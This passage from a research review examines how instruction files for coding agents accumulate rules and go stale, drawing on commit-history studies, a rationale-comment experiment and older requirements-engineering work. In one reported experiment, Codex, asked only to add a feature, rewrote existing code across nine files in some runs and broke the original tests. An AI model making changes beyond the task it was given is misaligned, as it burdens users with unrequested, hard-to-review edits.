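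The half-life of 3.1 commits is also short. It may be less than a week, since Chatlatanagulchai and colleagues found a median of about one day between commits to a CLAUDE.md. Few people forget the reason for a rule that quickly, but an agent does because it starts each session with an empty context, and agents now make many of these edits. However, the histories show only how the hazard falls, not why. The same curve would appear if developers tried out new rules for a few days and removed the ones that did not help.

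### Growth, rewrites and regrowth

Chakrabarti started from the repositories listed by Chatlatanagulchai and colleagues. He split every version of each instruction file into single rules and used a program to match the rules from one version to the next, so that a slightly reworded rule would not count as one deletion and one addition. In a hand-checked sample of 50 version changes, every match the program made was correct, and it found 93% of the matches it should have. This gave him 247,694 rule lifetimes in 1,867 repositories.

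On average, the number of rules peaked at 226% above the first version, but a few files that grew enormously raised that average. The median file ended with 19% more rules than it began with. The number of rules increased in 64% of the repositories with several versions and decreased in 27%. Rules became only about 5% longer, so files grew mainly because people added rules. *Toward an Evidence-Based Template for Agent Instruction Files* (2026) also finds that most changes are additions, though the pattern varies by format. AGENTS.md files accumulate text, while Cursor's older `.cursorrules` files have the highest share of deleted lines.

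Most removals happen in wholesale rewrites, which Chakrabarti defines as commits that remove at least 75% of the rules in a file that holds five or more. These commits accounted for 67.2% of 125,270 removals. Another 32.2% were ordinary deletions, and the rest were moves to another instruction file. The median rewrite removed 52 rules and added 12, and nearly a third of rewrites left the file empty. Only 5% of the commit messages gave excessive length as a reason, and none mentioned that the file had stopped working.

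The analysis treats rules removed by these rewrites as censored, meaning it stops tracking them at that point and does not count them as deleted. This is sensible for studying how people judge single rules, but it means the 74.5% "never deleted" figure describes what would happen if nobody ever rewrote a file. In the actual histories, about half of all the rules had disappeared by the end.

Instruction files start growing again after a rewrite. Chakrabarti followed 52 files for ten commits before and after their first rewrite. The median file had been growing by 2.8% per commit, lost 73.1% of its rules in the rewrite, and then grew by 4.8% per commit. Part of that increase arises because the same number of new rules is a larger percentage of a smaller file. Relative to its size just before the rewrite, the median file gained 21% in the ten commits before and 12% in the ten after. Over five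 commits, for which 111 files have data, it gained 11% before and 18% after, so it is unclear whether rewrites speed up growth. Ten commits after the rewrite, the 52 files were still 61% below their earlier size.

Some of the regrowth consists of rules that the file had contained before. Of these repeated rules, 60% restored one that a rewrite had removed.

Hassanzadeh Aliabadi (2026), in *Lessons Outlive Their Failures*, recorded the same cycle in one personal repository that three agent tools edited daily. His policy required a new rule or an enforced check for every mistake likely to recur. In 18 days the rule text grew from 4,921 words to 17,366. He then merged repeated clauses and cut long explanations, which reduced the text by 32%, to 11,877 words. Three weeks later it had grown back to 15,122.

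He had also limited the size of AGENTS.md. The file shrank from 3,543 words to 1,927 in a day, but the rules moved into skills and nested files, so the total did not fall. Chakrabarti's study leaves out skills, so some of the rules it counts as removed may have moved into skills too.

### Other explanations for the falling hazard

Lost rationales are one possible reason why old rules are safer from deletion than new ones. Chakrabarti tests four others.

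A rule's risk of deletion falls by about 4% with each commit. The risk would rise with age if developers mainly deleted rules that had gone stale, as Lehman's laws of software evolution might lead one to expect. The fall does not mean that old rules stay correct, because a stale rule that nobody notices will not be deleted. A gradual change in what the project is about should also raise the risk with age, and it should not matter who wrote the rule. Yet developers deleted their own rules 1.33 times as often as other people's. They may remember why they wrote them or feel freer to tidy their own work.

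Limited time could partly explain why rules become less likely to be deleted as they age. If maintainers had a fixed amount of effort for pruning, they would delete the same number of rules as files grew, so each rule's chance of being deleted would fall. Deletions do increase more slowly than file size, but a rule's chance of being deleted still falls with age after adjusting for size.

The strongest alternative explanation is that some rules are weak from the start and developers remove them early, leaving the rules worth keeping. The hazard, or the chance that a surviving rule is removed, would then fall with age even if everyone remembered every reason. In the main analysis, the geometric curve, which represents lost reasons, accounts for 82% of the variation in hazard with age, while a standard curve for a mixture of weak and strong rules fits worse than a flat line. With a second fitting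 method the gap is much smaller, at 66% for the geometric curve and 54% for the mixture. Both fitted curves imply that files never stop growing, but recording reasons would help a maintainer only if lost reasons are the problem.

Files in which a rule ever included a phrase that signals a reason, such as "because" or "so that", had a third fewer wholesale rewrites than other files of the same size and age. But teams that write down reasons may also be more careful in other ways. The keyword search found a reason in only 0.9% of rules, whereas Zarzycki, using language models, found one for about a quarter of the statements that tell an agent what to do. The search looked inside a single clause or sentence, so it would miss a reason given in the next one.

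Chakrabarti acknowledges that all this evidence is correlational, and he relies on an experiment to show cause. The histories also don't record how well agents worked, so they cannot support his statement that prompts grow "until agents become non-functional".

### The comment experiment

To measure surplus rules, Chakrabarti needed tasks for which the right set of rules is known. He adapted IFEval, a benchmark of writing requests with requirements that a short program can check, such as using no commas or writing exactly three sentences. He hid the requirements, two or three per task, and left only a general request such as "Write a haiku about Ireland in the style of Basho". A language model then had to work out the missing rules over many rounds:

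1. One model, the executor, does the task under the current list of rules.
2. Programs check its response against two hidden requirements chosen at random.
3. A failed check returns a vague complaint, such as "the response's word count is off". A passed check does not reveal which rule helped.
4. A maintainer model with no memory of earlier rounds reads the results and may add or delete rules, but not reword them.

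In one version of the experiment, the maintainer attaches a comment to each change for later maintainers to read. The harness removes the comments before the executor sees the rules. Each comment records the failure that prompted the rule, when it first appeared, a guess about the hidden requirement, and the evidence for that guess. It also lists what would disprove the guess and which guesses have already failed, since a later maintainer could easily try those again. For a rule that the letter e must appear exactly eight times, for example, the comment listed 6, 7, 10 and 15 as ruled out.

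After 51 rounds on 184 tasks, the prompts without comments had an average of 6.6 rules, while those with comments had 2.2, the same as the original instructions. Chakrabarti reports the percentage increase in rules over the original, called excess size, as 211.3% without comments and 1.4% with them.

Both sets of prompts met 44.0% of the hidden requirements, about twice as many as at the start but far fewer than the 85.6% the original instructions met. The commented prompts had the right number of rules, but many must have been the wrong ones. The comments prevented clutter but didn't help the maintainers discover what the task required.

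Shorter runs of 15 rounds on 64 tasks, each repeated three times, tested which part of the procedure mattered. Excess size, measured against a slightly smaller reference prompt, was 56.0% without comments, 12.7% with them, and 35.9% when maintainers wrote comments that nobody later read. Writing comments therefore gave almost half the benefit on its own, perhaps because the model had to state a hypothesis before adding a rule, although the margins of error are around 20 points.

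Other maintainers received comments from unrelated tasks. Their prompts ended up almost the same size as the reference (−0.2%), but the share of requirements they met was 5.1 points lower than for prompts maintained with the right comments. These maintainers also deleted freely, so a short file doesn't prove that it was pruned well.

The comment's format mattered a great deal. Excess size was +83.6% when maintainers wrote free-form notes about their strategy, about the same as the +84.1% without comments in that run, but −6.0% with the structured format. Chakrabarti says an earlier free-form version failed because its notes listed actions without outcomes, so later maintainers kept extending ideas that had not worked. He chose the structured format after trying five others on the same kind of task, so it may suit those tasks better than it suits real projects.

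The main result also comes from a small model, Claude Haiku 4.5. More capable maintainers added more surplus rules. Without comments, excess size was 68% for Haiku 4.5, 207% for Sonnet 5 and 572% for Opus 5. Comments reduced Opus 5's excess by 351 percentage points and raised the share of requirements it met by 8.3 percentage points, but its prompts were still more than three times the size of the original.

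### Comparison with ACE and Dynamic Cheatsheet

Other researchers have built systems that let a model maintain its own notes. *Agentic Context Engineering* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) introduces ACE, which keeps a list of short entries and counts how often each one helped or harmed. After a task, a model proposes new entries, and ordinary code appends them and merges near-duplicates. *Dynamic Cheatsheet* (Suzgun, Yuksekgonul and colleagues, 2025) describes a system in which a model revises the whole memory after each task, refining some entries and removing others. Neither system requires the model to record why an entry exists.

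Chakrabarti adapted both to maintain binding rules and compared them with his comments over six rounds. He used 32 tasks from CodeIF, a benchmark covering coding conventions such as names and imports, and 32 from WildIFEval, a benchmark of real users' requests. A language model judged the responses.

| Maintainer | CodeIF: excess size | CodeIF: requirements met | WildIFEval: excess size | WildIFEval: requirements met |
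|---|---|---|---|---|
| No comments | +1.7% | 34.4% | +38.5% | 42.7% |
| ACE-style | +29.9% | 28.3% | +95.7% | 40.9% |
| Dynamic Cheatsheet | +101.0% | 33.2% | +305.7% | 48.8% |
| Comments | −32.7% | 35.7% | +14.5% | 47.8% |

Prompts with comments were the smallest on both benchmarks and met about as many requirements as the best alternative. On CodeIF, they ended with fewer rules than the original prompt and left most requirements unmet, so they probably lacked some rules they needed. Prompts without comments hardly grew on CodeIF, which suggests that six rounds are too few to show much accumulation there.

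The comparison is somewhat unfair because ACE was not designed to be brief. Zhang and colleagues argue that models work better with long, detailed notes and can pick out what is relevant. Chakrabarti replies that ACE's entries are advice, which a model can ignore with little harm, whereas rules in an instruction file apply to everything the agent produces.

Zhang and colleagues designed ACE to keep a model from rewriting all its notes at once. In one test on AppWorld, a benchmark of tasks in everyday apps, a model that rewrote all its notes at every step cut them from 18,282 tokens to 122 in one rewrite. Accuracy fell from 66.7% to 57.1%, below the 63.7% the model achieved with no notes. Small edits prevent such a collapse, but they do not keep the list of notes short. *Counterfactual Distillation* (2026) reports that the released ACE code only appends entries and does not prune them effectively,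 and therefore sets a limit of 100 entries.

### Pruning real instruction files

Chakrabarti also tested comments on 11 real instruction files that their projects later rewrote. Claude Opus 5.5 read each project's history up to the commit before the rewrite and commented on every rule, giving its likely reason, what had happened since, and what a maintainer should do next. Claude Sonnet 5 then pruned the old file once with these comments and once without. Claude Haiku 4.5 attempted 37 tasks, reconstructed from later commits, under each version of the file. Two other models judged how many of the applicable rules in the project's rewritten file each response followed.

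| Version of the file | Rules on average | Rules followed |
|---|---|---|
| Untouched | 111.4 | 42.1% |
| The project's own rewrite | 27.4 | 37.5% |
| Pruned without comments | 104.7 | 37.6% |
| Pruned with comments | 92.4 | 44.2% |

The maintainer deleted nearly three times as many rules with comments as without them, and the agent's responses followed more of the rules that counted. The paper's headline improvement of 17.7% is relative to the projects' own rewrites. The gain over leaving the file alone is 2.1 percentage points, and the paper reports no significance test for it. It is safer to conclude that the maintainer removed 17% of the rules without apparent harm.

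Even that is based on only 11 files and a single pruning run. The 680 pairs of tasks and rules behind the percentages come from only 37 tasks, so they are not independent. Chakrabarti also kept only tasks where the response under the untouched file had followed at least one rule, which favours that file over the rewrite. The rewritten file still came last, even though it contains exactly the rules that the judges scored. The two judges often disagreed about whether a rule applied.

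Besides rationales, the comments included recommendations from a stronger model that had read the project's history, while the maintainer without comments had only the file. That advice may explain some of the 6.6-point difference between the two pruned versions. A fairer test would give both maintainers the same history and recommendations, but give the reasons to only one.

Heavy cuts can succeed when a team can test the result. Anthropic removed more than 80% of Claude Code's system prompt for its newer models, including repeated instructions, with no measurable loss on its coding evaluations. Most projects have no such evaluations for their instruction files, so a record of why each rule was added is more useful to them.

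### Writing a useful rationale comment

Claude Code already supports the arrangement in the experiment. According to Anthropic, it strips block-level HTML comments from CLAUDE.md before the text reaches the model, so they take up no context in ordinary sessions. They remain visible when the agent opens the file with its Read tool, as it would to edit it. In the warehouse service's file, a commented rule might look like this:

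```
<!-- Added 2026-09-14, when we used Claude Sonnet 5.5.
     Failure: asked to fix a typo in stock.py, the agent
     also reformatted 31 unrelated files.
     Tried first: "Keep changes small". It did not help.
     Retest: repeat the typo task without this rule.
     Remove if: the agent leaves the other files alone. -->
- Change only the files that the task names.
```

The comment gives a later maintainer a specific failure to test for and keeps them from going back to wording that did not work. It also helps resolve the conflict between this rule and "Add a test for every new function". The team wanted to stop unrelated reformatting and did not object to new tests, so a maintainer can safely change the rule to "Change only the files that the task names and their tests".

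Hassanzadeh Aliabadi recommends recording the model version and a retest date, because nothing signals that a model upgrade has made a rule unnecessary. For older rules without a comment, `git log -S'Change only the files' -- CLAUDE.md` lists the commits that added or removed the phrase, and their messages may explain why.

If a tool does not strip comments, the agent reads them along with the rules. Chakrabarti tested this, and the prompts ended 28.6 points larger relative to the original without meeting more requirements. Teams using such a tool can put the same information in the commit message instead. Chakrabarti also advises keeping a person involved in deletions and excluding safety-related rules from automatic pruning, since a model may wrongly classify a reason as obsolete.

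## What research on ageing requirements and documentation found

Software teams kept documents that were no longer useful long before coding agents existed. A requirements specification lists what a system must do, and requirements engineering is the discipline of writing and maintaining such lists. About half of the statements in an instruction file are rules, like those in a specification, and nearly a third are descriptions, like those in ordinary documentation. Research on specifications and documentation is therefore relevant, although it mostly covers documents written for human readers.

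### Lehman's laws of software evolution

The oldest theory of why software has to keep changing grew out of a 1968 study of programming at IBM and of the company's mainframe operating system, OS/360. Lehman, in *Laws of Software Evolution Revisited* (1996), restates all eight of the resulting laws, which he had developed over twenty years. They apply to programs that solve a problem in the real world. Four of them have a counterpart in instruction files:

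- **Continuing change:** a program becomes less satisfactory unless its developers keep adapting it.
- **Increasing complexity:** each change makes a program more complex unless somebody works to reduce the complexity.
- **Continuing growth:** developers must keep adding functions to keep users satisfied.
- **Declining quality:** users see a program getting worse unless developers maintain it rigorously as its surroundings change.

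Lehman attributes the decline to the assumptions built into every program. They may all be valid at first, but more of them become false as the world changes. "API handlers live in `src/api/handlers/`" is a written assumption of this kind.

In Lehman's account, users notice that a program behaves wrongly and demand a fix. Instruction files get less of this feedback because an agent given a wrong path often finds the right one and finishes the task. Lehman predicts that quality will decline unless somebody corrects the outdated assumptions. This is compatible with Chakrabarti's finding that developers seldom delete old rules.

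Lehman also observed that installing a program changes the activity it serves, which creates new mismatches. An outdated instruction file can have the opposite effect, because agents that follow it make the code match it more closely. For example, if a project has moved to logging but the file still requires print(), an agent that obeys the file will add new print calls. Someone who later compares the file with the code will find evidence for both conventions.

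Rickard's *Laws of Software Evolution* quotes an earlier version of the first law, which adds that decay continues until a team judges it cheaper to replace the system. A wholesale rewrite of an instruction file resembles such a replacement, but it is weak evidence that the file had decayed badly, because replacing a working program is expensive, while anyone can empty a Markdown file in seconds.

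The laws rest on little evidence. Lehman acknowledged that he had studied about five systems, with some twenty data points at best, and called the laws an emerging theory. A later test of all eight laws confirmed only two, continuing change and continuing growth.

### Volatile and obsolete requirements

Requirements engineers distinguish volatile requirements, which change often, from obsolete ones, which have lost their purpose but remain on the list. *Obsolete software requirements* (Wnuk, Gorschek and Zahda, 2012) defines an obsolete requirement as one that no current or future release needs and that has little or no business value for customers or users. It may or may not already be in the product.

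Their definition comes from a web survey in April and May 2011. They recruited 219 people from 45 countries through personal contacts, mailing lists and social networks, and more than half worked for companies with over 500 employees. Of the respondents, 84.3% said obsolete requirements had a serious or somewhat serious effect on product development, and another 6% called the effect very serious. But 73.6% said their process for managing requirements did not account for obsolete ones. Most of those who looked for them did so by hand, and fewer than 10% of the answers mentioned any automation. These are opinions from volunteers, who may care about the problem more than most, and the survey did not measure the actual effect.

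Wnuk and colleagues suggest that having a process for handling obsolete requirements reduces the harm they cause. Ten of the 21 respondents who considered obsolete requirements trivial had a process, compared with 26% of the whole sample. However, managers were more likely than developers to report a process, so the respondents' jobs may explain part of the difference. The researchers also note that 69% of those who found the problem very serious had no process, but this does not support their argument because the figure for all respondents was slightly higher.

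Respondents also rated how likely obsolete requirements were to harm projects of different sizes, from 1 (not likely) to 5 (very likely).

| Requirements in the project | Average rating |
|---|---|
| About 10 | 2.17 |
| About 100 | 2.70 |
| About 1,000 | 3.38 |
| More than 10,000 | 3.73 |

The ratings probably understate the risk for the median instruction file in Chakrabarti's collection, which has 39 rules and would fall near the harmless end of this scale. Developers look up the requirements for the feature they are building and can ignore the rest, but a coding agent receives every line of the main instruction file in every session, so a single obsolete rule can affect work many times a day.

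The usual way of handling obsolete requirements does not suit instruction files either. In more than 60% of the answers, people favoured keeping them with the status "obsolete", while 22% were for moving them to a separate section and about 9% for deleting them. Wnuk and colleagues think that people keep old requirements as a record of the product's history. A human reader can skip a rule labelled obsolete, but the harness still sends it to the model, which must then disregard it. A team that wants the history can move the rule, with the reason for its removal, to the commit message or to a document that the agent does not load.

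Respondents rated incorrect or misunderstood requirements as the most likely to become obsolete (3.88 out of 5), followed by inconsistent ones (3.74) and ambiguous ones (3.72). They rated requirements based on standards and laws as the least likely. Wnuk and colleagues note that bad wording should not by itself make a requirement obsolete. One explanation they give for the high ratings is that people put little work into requirements they expect to drop.

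Cai and colleagues' counts of rule changes show a similar contrast between business logic and security, but they measure volatility, which doesn't show whether a rule is correct. A team may keep a rule correct by updating it every time a directory moves, and a rule that nobody touches may be stable or obsolete. Practitioners surveyed for *Status Quo in Requirements Engineering* (2018) also reported that they rarely change specifications.

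### Documentation debt and requirements debt

Programmers use "technical debt" for a shortcut that saves work now but adds work later. The principal is the work needed to fix the shortcut, and the interest is the extra work it causes until then. One recognised form is documentation debt, where documentation no longer matches the code. *When Instruction Files Go Stale* (Mehtiyev, Tadesse and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to instruction files. For a stale path, the principal is a one-line edit, and the interest is whatever extra work the line causes in each session.

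A repair is worthwhile when n × i is greater than p, where p is the time the repair takes, i is the average time lost per affected session and n is the number of affected sessions still to come. Suppose that correcting the line about API handlers takes ten minutes, including review, and that the wrong path wastes 30 seconds of a session. The repair saves time overall after 20 such sessions. A person who goes to the wrong directory once will probably remember the right one, so a team of five might lose those 30 seconds only five times. An agent starts each session with an empty context, so it can lose them again in every affected session.

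The calculation depends on in how many sessions an agent acts on the line, because agents read every line but do not act on all of them. In one of the three cases that Mehtiyev and colleagues tested, agents never used the stale path because their tasks did not need it.

The debt metaphor is less useful for surplus rules. A maintainer who finds a stale path can look up the correct one, but may need several test runs to decide whether a rule is surplus. The principal, meaning the work of repair, then includes finding out whether anything needs repair.

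The related term requirements debt means a gap between what users need and what a team has specified or built. In an instruction file, this gap is a missing rule. Chatlatanagulchai and colleagues warn that agents may write code that works but is vulnerable to attack if the file has no security guidelines, and they recommend a mandatory section on security and similar qualities. Pruning a file can create requirements debt while reducing the other kind, so a shorter file is not always better.

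The extra work caused by outdated references can be easier to measure when agents do the work. Mehtiyev and colleagues point out that a developer who works around an outdated reference may leave no trace, whereas an agent's detour can appear in its recorded tool calls. A team that keeps session logs can search them for paths and commands that came from the instruction file and failed. The search will miss some cases, because a shell can report success for a test command that ran no tests.

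### Comments and code

Code comments closely resemble the descriptions in an instruction file, because both describe code that can change while the text stays the same. *Do code and comments co-evolve?* (Fluri, Würsch and Gall, 2007) studied the histories of three open-source programs, ArgoUML, Azureus and JDT Core. It reported that 97% of comment changes happened in the same revision as the related code change, and that developers barely commented new code.

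The 97% figure does not show that comments were carefully maintained, because it leaves out comments that should have changed but did not. *A Large-Scale Empirical Study on Code-Comment Inconsistencies* (Wen, Nagy and colleagues, 2019) reports that the figure is also limited to comment changes prompted by a code change. These made up 23%, 52% and 43% of all comment changes in the three programs.

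A second study, *Analyzing the co-evolution of comments and source code* (2009), by Fluri, Würsch and colleagues, covered eight systems. In six of them, code and comments changed together in 90% of cases. But when developers changed an API, the interface that other code relies on, they updated the comments in a later revision.

Wen and colleagues measured how often a change to code led to a change in a comment. They analysed 3.3 million commits from 1,500 Java projects, using a program that compares the structure of the code before and after each commit. Between 13% and 20% of code changes came with a change to the comments on the method or class, depending on how often both kinds of comment changed together. Their measure differs from the one in the earlier work, although they say their result confirms it. Developers can make nearly all their comment changes at the right time and still leave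 many other comments untouched. The remaining 80% to 87% is not an error rate, because most code changes need no new comment.

Renaming was among the changes least likely to prompt a comment update, which is a problem for instruction files that contain many paths and function names. In Alluxio, a data storage project, a developer renamed a variable, and a comment used the old name for another 20 days. In Apache Cordova, a comment was out of date for a year before somebody corrected it. A developer on bitcoinj, a Bitcoin library, fixed a misspelled setting in the code but not in an example in a comment. An agent that finds such an example in its instructions may well copy it.

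A comment is usually in the same source file as the code it describes, so a developer can see it while making the change. The instruction file is often in another directory, so developers probably update it even less reliably than comments. An agent has the instruction file in its context while it edits the code, which should make a mismatch easier to notice. But agents don't necessarily fix what they notice, and none of those that Mehtiyev and colleagues tested repaired the stale line.

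In *Context Rot in AI-Assisted Software Development*, Treude and Baltes (2026) explain that documentation goes stale because people update it by hand, when they happen to think of it, whereas compilers and automated tests check code continuously. They argue that tools for checking older kinds of documentation can also check instruction files. As a first test, they ran DOCER, a checker for README files and wikis, and it flagged possibly stale references in 23% of 356 repositories. They acknowledge that team conventions are hard to turn into a query against the code, so this approach suits descriptions better than rules.

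Some of the repairs that Wen and colleagues found would also work in an instruction file. Developers of Apache Groovy, a programming language, replaced a list of supported Java versions in a comment with a reference to the variable that holds the list, so nobody has to update the comment when the versions change. In an instruction file, a reference like this would require the agent to take an extra step to look up the value, which is worthwhile for facts that change often and that few tasks need.

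### Traceability

Traceability is the ability to follow a requirement back to its origin and forward to the code that meets it. In *An analysis of the requirements traceability problem*, Gotel and Finkelstein (1994) drew on studies involving more than 100 practitioners. They found that most problems blamed on poor traceability arose in the part of a requirement's history that explains where it came from, before it entered the specification.

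Most rules in instruction files also come with no stated reason, so a maintainer can often see what a rule requires but not who needed it or why.

Forward links decay for a different reason. According to Rahimi and Cleland-Huang's *Evolving software trace links between requirements and source code*, developers restructure code without updating the links. Their tool, Trace Link Evolver, detects the restructuring and uses heuristics to update the links. A path in an instruction file is a link of this kind, and a similar tool could update the path to the API handlers when they move to `src/routes/`. The instruction "Change only the files that the task names" points to no particular code, so no tool can update it this way, and the useful link for it is to the incident that prompted it.

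The usual objection to recording links is cost. Ruiz and colleagues (2023) surveyed 55 practitioners and interviewed 14, and found that cost discouraged them from more mature tracing practices, even though they expected the benefits to be greater. The balance of benefit to cost may be better for instruction files, because an agent that adds a rule after a mistake still has the mistake in its context and can record the reason in the same edit, with little extra work for the developer.

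Most instruction files also list their rules as plain bullet points, without stable identifiers. Formal specifications often number their requirements, so a test or commit message can refer to requirement 14. A rule without a number has to be quoted, and a search for the quotation fails once somebody rewords the rule.

### Lost reasons and decision records

Developers had trouble recovering the reasons for code long before they had the same trouble with instructions. According to Chakrabarti, a 2006 study by LaToza and colleagues found that developers' most serious problem is working out why code was written the way it was. Comments can preserve those reasons, but Wen and colleagues found cases where developers simply deleted such a comment after a code change made it outdated. In 2017, developers of the Apache Cassandra database added a comment explaining an odd variable name, two years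 after the variable was introduced.

Some teams keep the reasons for important decisions in architecture decision records. Each is a short document, usually in the repository, that covers one decision. It typically gives the circumstances, the decision, its expected consequences and its status. If the team changes a decision, it writes a new record and marks the old one as superseded, so the reasons for both decisions remain available.

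A separate record for every rule would be too much work. Outside wholesale rewrites, the files in Chakrabarti's collection gained an average of 4.7 rules per commit, and many rules concern small habits of the agent that nobody would call architecture. But one decision can justify several rules. If the warehouse team records its move from print to logging as decision 7, it can cite that number wherever a rule depends on it:

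```
<!-- Reason: decision 7 -->
- Use the logging library for progress messages.
```

When the team supersedes the decision, `git grep -n "decision 7"` lists the rules to reconsider, even if somebody has reworded them. Related rules otherwise lack a stable reference like this. Putting the reference in a comment also avoids prompting the agent to read the record in every session, at least in tools that strip comments.

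Chakrabarti did not test decision records, but his structured comments worked better than free-form notes. This suggests that a decision record would probably be more useful if it included what went wrong before and what would justify a change, as well as the chosen design.

### Written rules in organisations

Companies and universities also accumulate written rules, and sociologists have studied how these rules change over their lifetimes. Chakrabarti borrows the form of his deletion hazard from this research, particularly from March, Schulz and Zhou. The method, event-history analysis, follows each rule from the day it appears. For each age, it estimates how likely a rule is to have an event, such as a revision or suspension, if it has not already had one.

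It suits instruction files because Git records when each line was added and removed. Chakrabarti also cites March and colleagues to support treating rules lost in a wholesale rewrite as censored, because such a rewrite can remove rules that nobody judged individually.

His model, however, leaves out revision. The hazard depends only on the time since a rule first appeared, so the model treats a 50-commit-old rule that somebody revised last week like one that nobody has reread. A maintainer who rewords a rule has read it and decided to keep it, which is evidence that the rule was still wanted on that date. Measuring the time since the last revision as well would help to separate old rules that people have chosen to keep from those they have forgotten.

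The comparison between organisational rules and instruction files is weaker on authority. An organisation's rule usually belongs to an office or committee that can explain or suspend it. In many repositories, anyone whose change passes review can edit the instruction file, and no particular person is responsible for a given line. Since developers delete their own rules more readily than other people's, naming an owner for each rule would probably help.

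### Requirements engineering for prompts and agents

Since 2025, researchers have begun to treat prompts and agent instructions as requirements. *Promptware Engineering* (2025) argues that a prompt's requirements must account for what the model can do as well as what the user wants. Unlike ordinary specifications, prompts can therefore become outdated when the model changes. "Think step by step before you edit" may have been necessary for one model and pointless for its successor, even if the team's wishes and code stayed the same. The paper also notes that older specification techniques rely on formal syntax, while prompts use natural language and are often ambiguous.

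*Specifying the Delegated-Autonomy Boundary* (2026) also covers what an agent may do without asking. In one example, a code review agent can read proposed changes but not alter the repository. Traditional specifications concentrate on a system's behaviour and have no obvious place for such limits. The paper lists turning these requirements into controls on the running system as an open problem. The harness can already enforce simple permissions, and does so more reliably than an instruction file, which the model may ignore.

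*Agentic Software Engineering* (2025) proposes giving agents better specifications for individual tasks, called "BriefingScripts". These are work orders that a team can test and keeps under version control, and they change as the task proceeds. A brief has less time to go stale than a standing instruction file because it is used only until the task ends. Moving details of a current project from AGENTS.md into its brief would remove some lines before they go stale.

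Practitioners disagree about how much consistency agents need. In interviews for *The EPIC Framework for Spec-Driven Development* (2026), one participant used requirement numbers to check that specifications covered every product requirement, and another had seen agents use different names for the same concept. A third was confident that agents could handle inconsistency, saying that "in the AI world, it doesn't matter". That may be true of names, which an agent can often match from context, but it is less convincing for conflicting rules, because the repository may not show which rule the team still wants.

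Checking a specification's quality does not show whether it is current. *Software Engineering for LLM-Based Agents* (2026), a survey, describes an analysis that checked 878 cybersecurity skills for required inputs, expected outputs, scope limits and concrete examples. A skill can have all four and still name a tool that the team has abandoned. The survey also notes that researchers treat the presence of a configuration file as a sign of adoption without observing whether anyone actively uses it.

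Chatlatanagulchai and colleagues give the most direct advice on ageing. They worry that instruction files will become logs that people only add to. They recommend reviewing changes to the files as carefully as changes to other configuration, keeping a changelog and adopting semantic versioning, in which the version number indicates whether an update may break users' code. Version numbers seem the least useful of these, because other software rarely depends on a particular version of an AGENTS.md and Git already identifies every revision. A changelog is worth the effort if it records why the team added or removed a rule, which Git's list of changed lines does not show. It should be a separate file so that the agent does not load the history of deleted rules along with the current ones.

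## What agents do when an instruction is out of date

Agents usually follow an outdated instruction when it applies to their task. An outdated convention, such as "Use print() for progress messages", leads an agent to write code that does not match the rest of the project. An outdated path or command usually fails, and the agent then finds another way to do the job, so the main effect is wasted work.

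### Outdated conventions

Xu and Wu built 40 small Python projects in which the existing code consistently uses one convention and the instruction file requires another. The prompt described only a feature to add, which involved four or five choices between such conventions, for example whether to use print or logging. The projects covered 16 kinds of choice. For each kind, the instruction file required one option in some projects and the other option in the rest, so a model's own preference for logging, say, could not determine the result.

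Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Codex with GPT-6 Sol each attempted every project four times, for a total of 320 runs. In two of the four attempts, the user's own instruction file contained an extra sentence. Without that sentence, 90.1% of 720 choices matched the instruction file, 4.2% matched the existing code, and the rest matched neither.

Claude Code named the conflicts in its final reply in 79 of 80 runs, yet 86.2% of its choices in those runs followed the file. In one reply, it listed modules that use logging and other established conventions, and said that they "go against CLAUDE.md". Codex named a conflict in only two of its 80 replies. In 60 runs it followed the file without comment, and in the other 20 it also rewrote existing code to match the file. These rewrites removed a median of 198 lines from nine files. When the researchers restored each project's original tests,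 the tests failed in 17 of the 20 runs.

In one of these runs, Codex replaced `Column`, a fixed set of named values, with plain strings, so the original tests could no longer import `Column`. A failure like this does not prove the new version had bugs, because a developer who changed the interface on purpose would update the tests too. But the user had asked only for a new feature, and would have had to review changes across the whole project.

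The 90.1% is not quite an error rate either, because such a file may describe a new standard that the team hasn't applied yet. Xu and Wu meant the file to be outdated, but nothing in the prompt indicated this, so the agents' choice was a reasonable guess.

Mohammadi, Klein and colleagues (2026), in *The Working Set of a Coding Agent*, measured how much harm a wrong standard does compared with having none. They wrote ten coding rules for choices where one option is clearly better, such as counting money in whole cents rather than in floating-point numbers, which can introduce rounding errors. The existing code used the better option. Each condition had ten trials of twelve tasks each.

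| Written standard | Decisions scored | Better form chosen |
|---|---|---|
| Agrees with the code | 1,125 | 100% |
| None | 1,065 | 33% |
| Requires the worse form | 1,195 | 0% |

Mohammadi and colleagues conclude that deleting an out-of-date convention file is better than keeping it. This holds for their file, in which every scored rule was wrong. Most lines in a real file may still be correct, so the result better supports removing the stale line than removing the whole file. Correcting the line is better still, since agents given a correct standard chose the better form every time.

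#### What agents copy when there is no rule

The 33% is surprisingly low, because other experiments found that agents reliably copy existing code. In *Precedent or Intent?*, Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2026) had agents add an endpoint (an address at which a program answers requests) to a small web service. When every existing endpoint used a form the agents would not have chosen themselves, the agents copied it in 359 of 360 runs.

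The difference probably has two causes. Zhu and colleagues told the agents to follow the conventions of the existing code, whereas Mohammadi and colleagues apparently gave them no standard and left them to work out what to follow. The position of the examples also matters. In the web service, agents adopted a form in 96% of runs when three examples of it were in the files most closely related to the new endpoint. They adopted it in only 4% when the three examples were in files for another part of the service, because the closest files used the other form.

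Agents were much less predictable when the closest files were inconsistent. They adopted a form in 21% of runs if one of the three closest files used it and in 49% if two did. A maintainer can therefore delete a stale convention from the instruction file with little risk if all the nearby code already follows the new one. If the team has converted only some of the modules, correcting the line is safer than deleting it.

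#### Why agents side with the file

Xu and Wu attribute their result to the instruction hierarchy, since the model receives the file as an instruction and the code as tool output. *Harness-IF* (2026) tested 12 models on 256 rules and found that they follow project files more reliably than tool and skill descriptions, which is consistent with this explanation.

The hierarchy probably explains only part of this behavior. Mohammadi and colleagues put their rules in STYLE.md, which harnesses do not normally load, so the agents presumably opened it with a tool, just as they opened the code. In 39 trials on two harnesses where the document and the code disagreed, the agents followed the document on every contested decision. The tasks apparently told the agents to reread the document, which would have given it some of the user's authority.

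A written rule may also be clearer than an example. Zhu and colleagues put either a written rule or a code example in the task description when all the existing code used the opposite form. Agents passed the tests and used the requested form in 59 of 60 runs with the rule and in 38 of 60 with the example. The rule also included a statement that it took precedence over existing code, so it is unclear how much of the difference came from clearer wording.

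A model's own habits can weaken this effect. All 12 models in *Harness-IF* complied less well with rules that went against their usual behaviour. That may be why Claude Code followed the file in fewer than half of its choices about money and configuration in Xu and Wu's projects. Such exceptions are not reliable, since the agents Mohammadi and colleagues tested used floating-point numbers for money when the standard required it.

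### Outdated paths and commands

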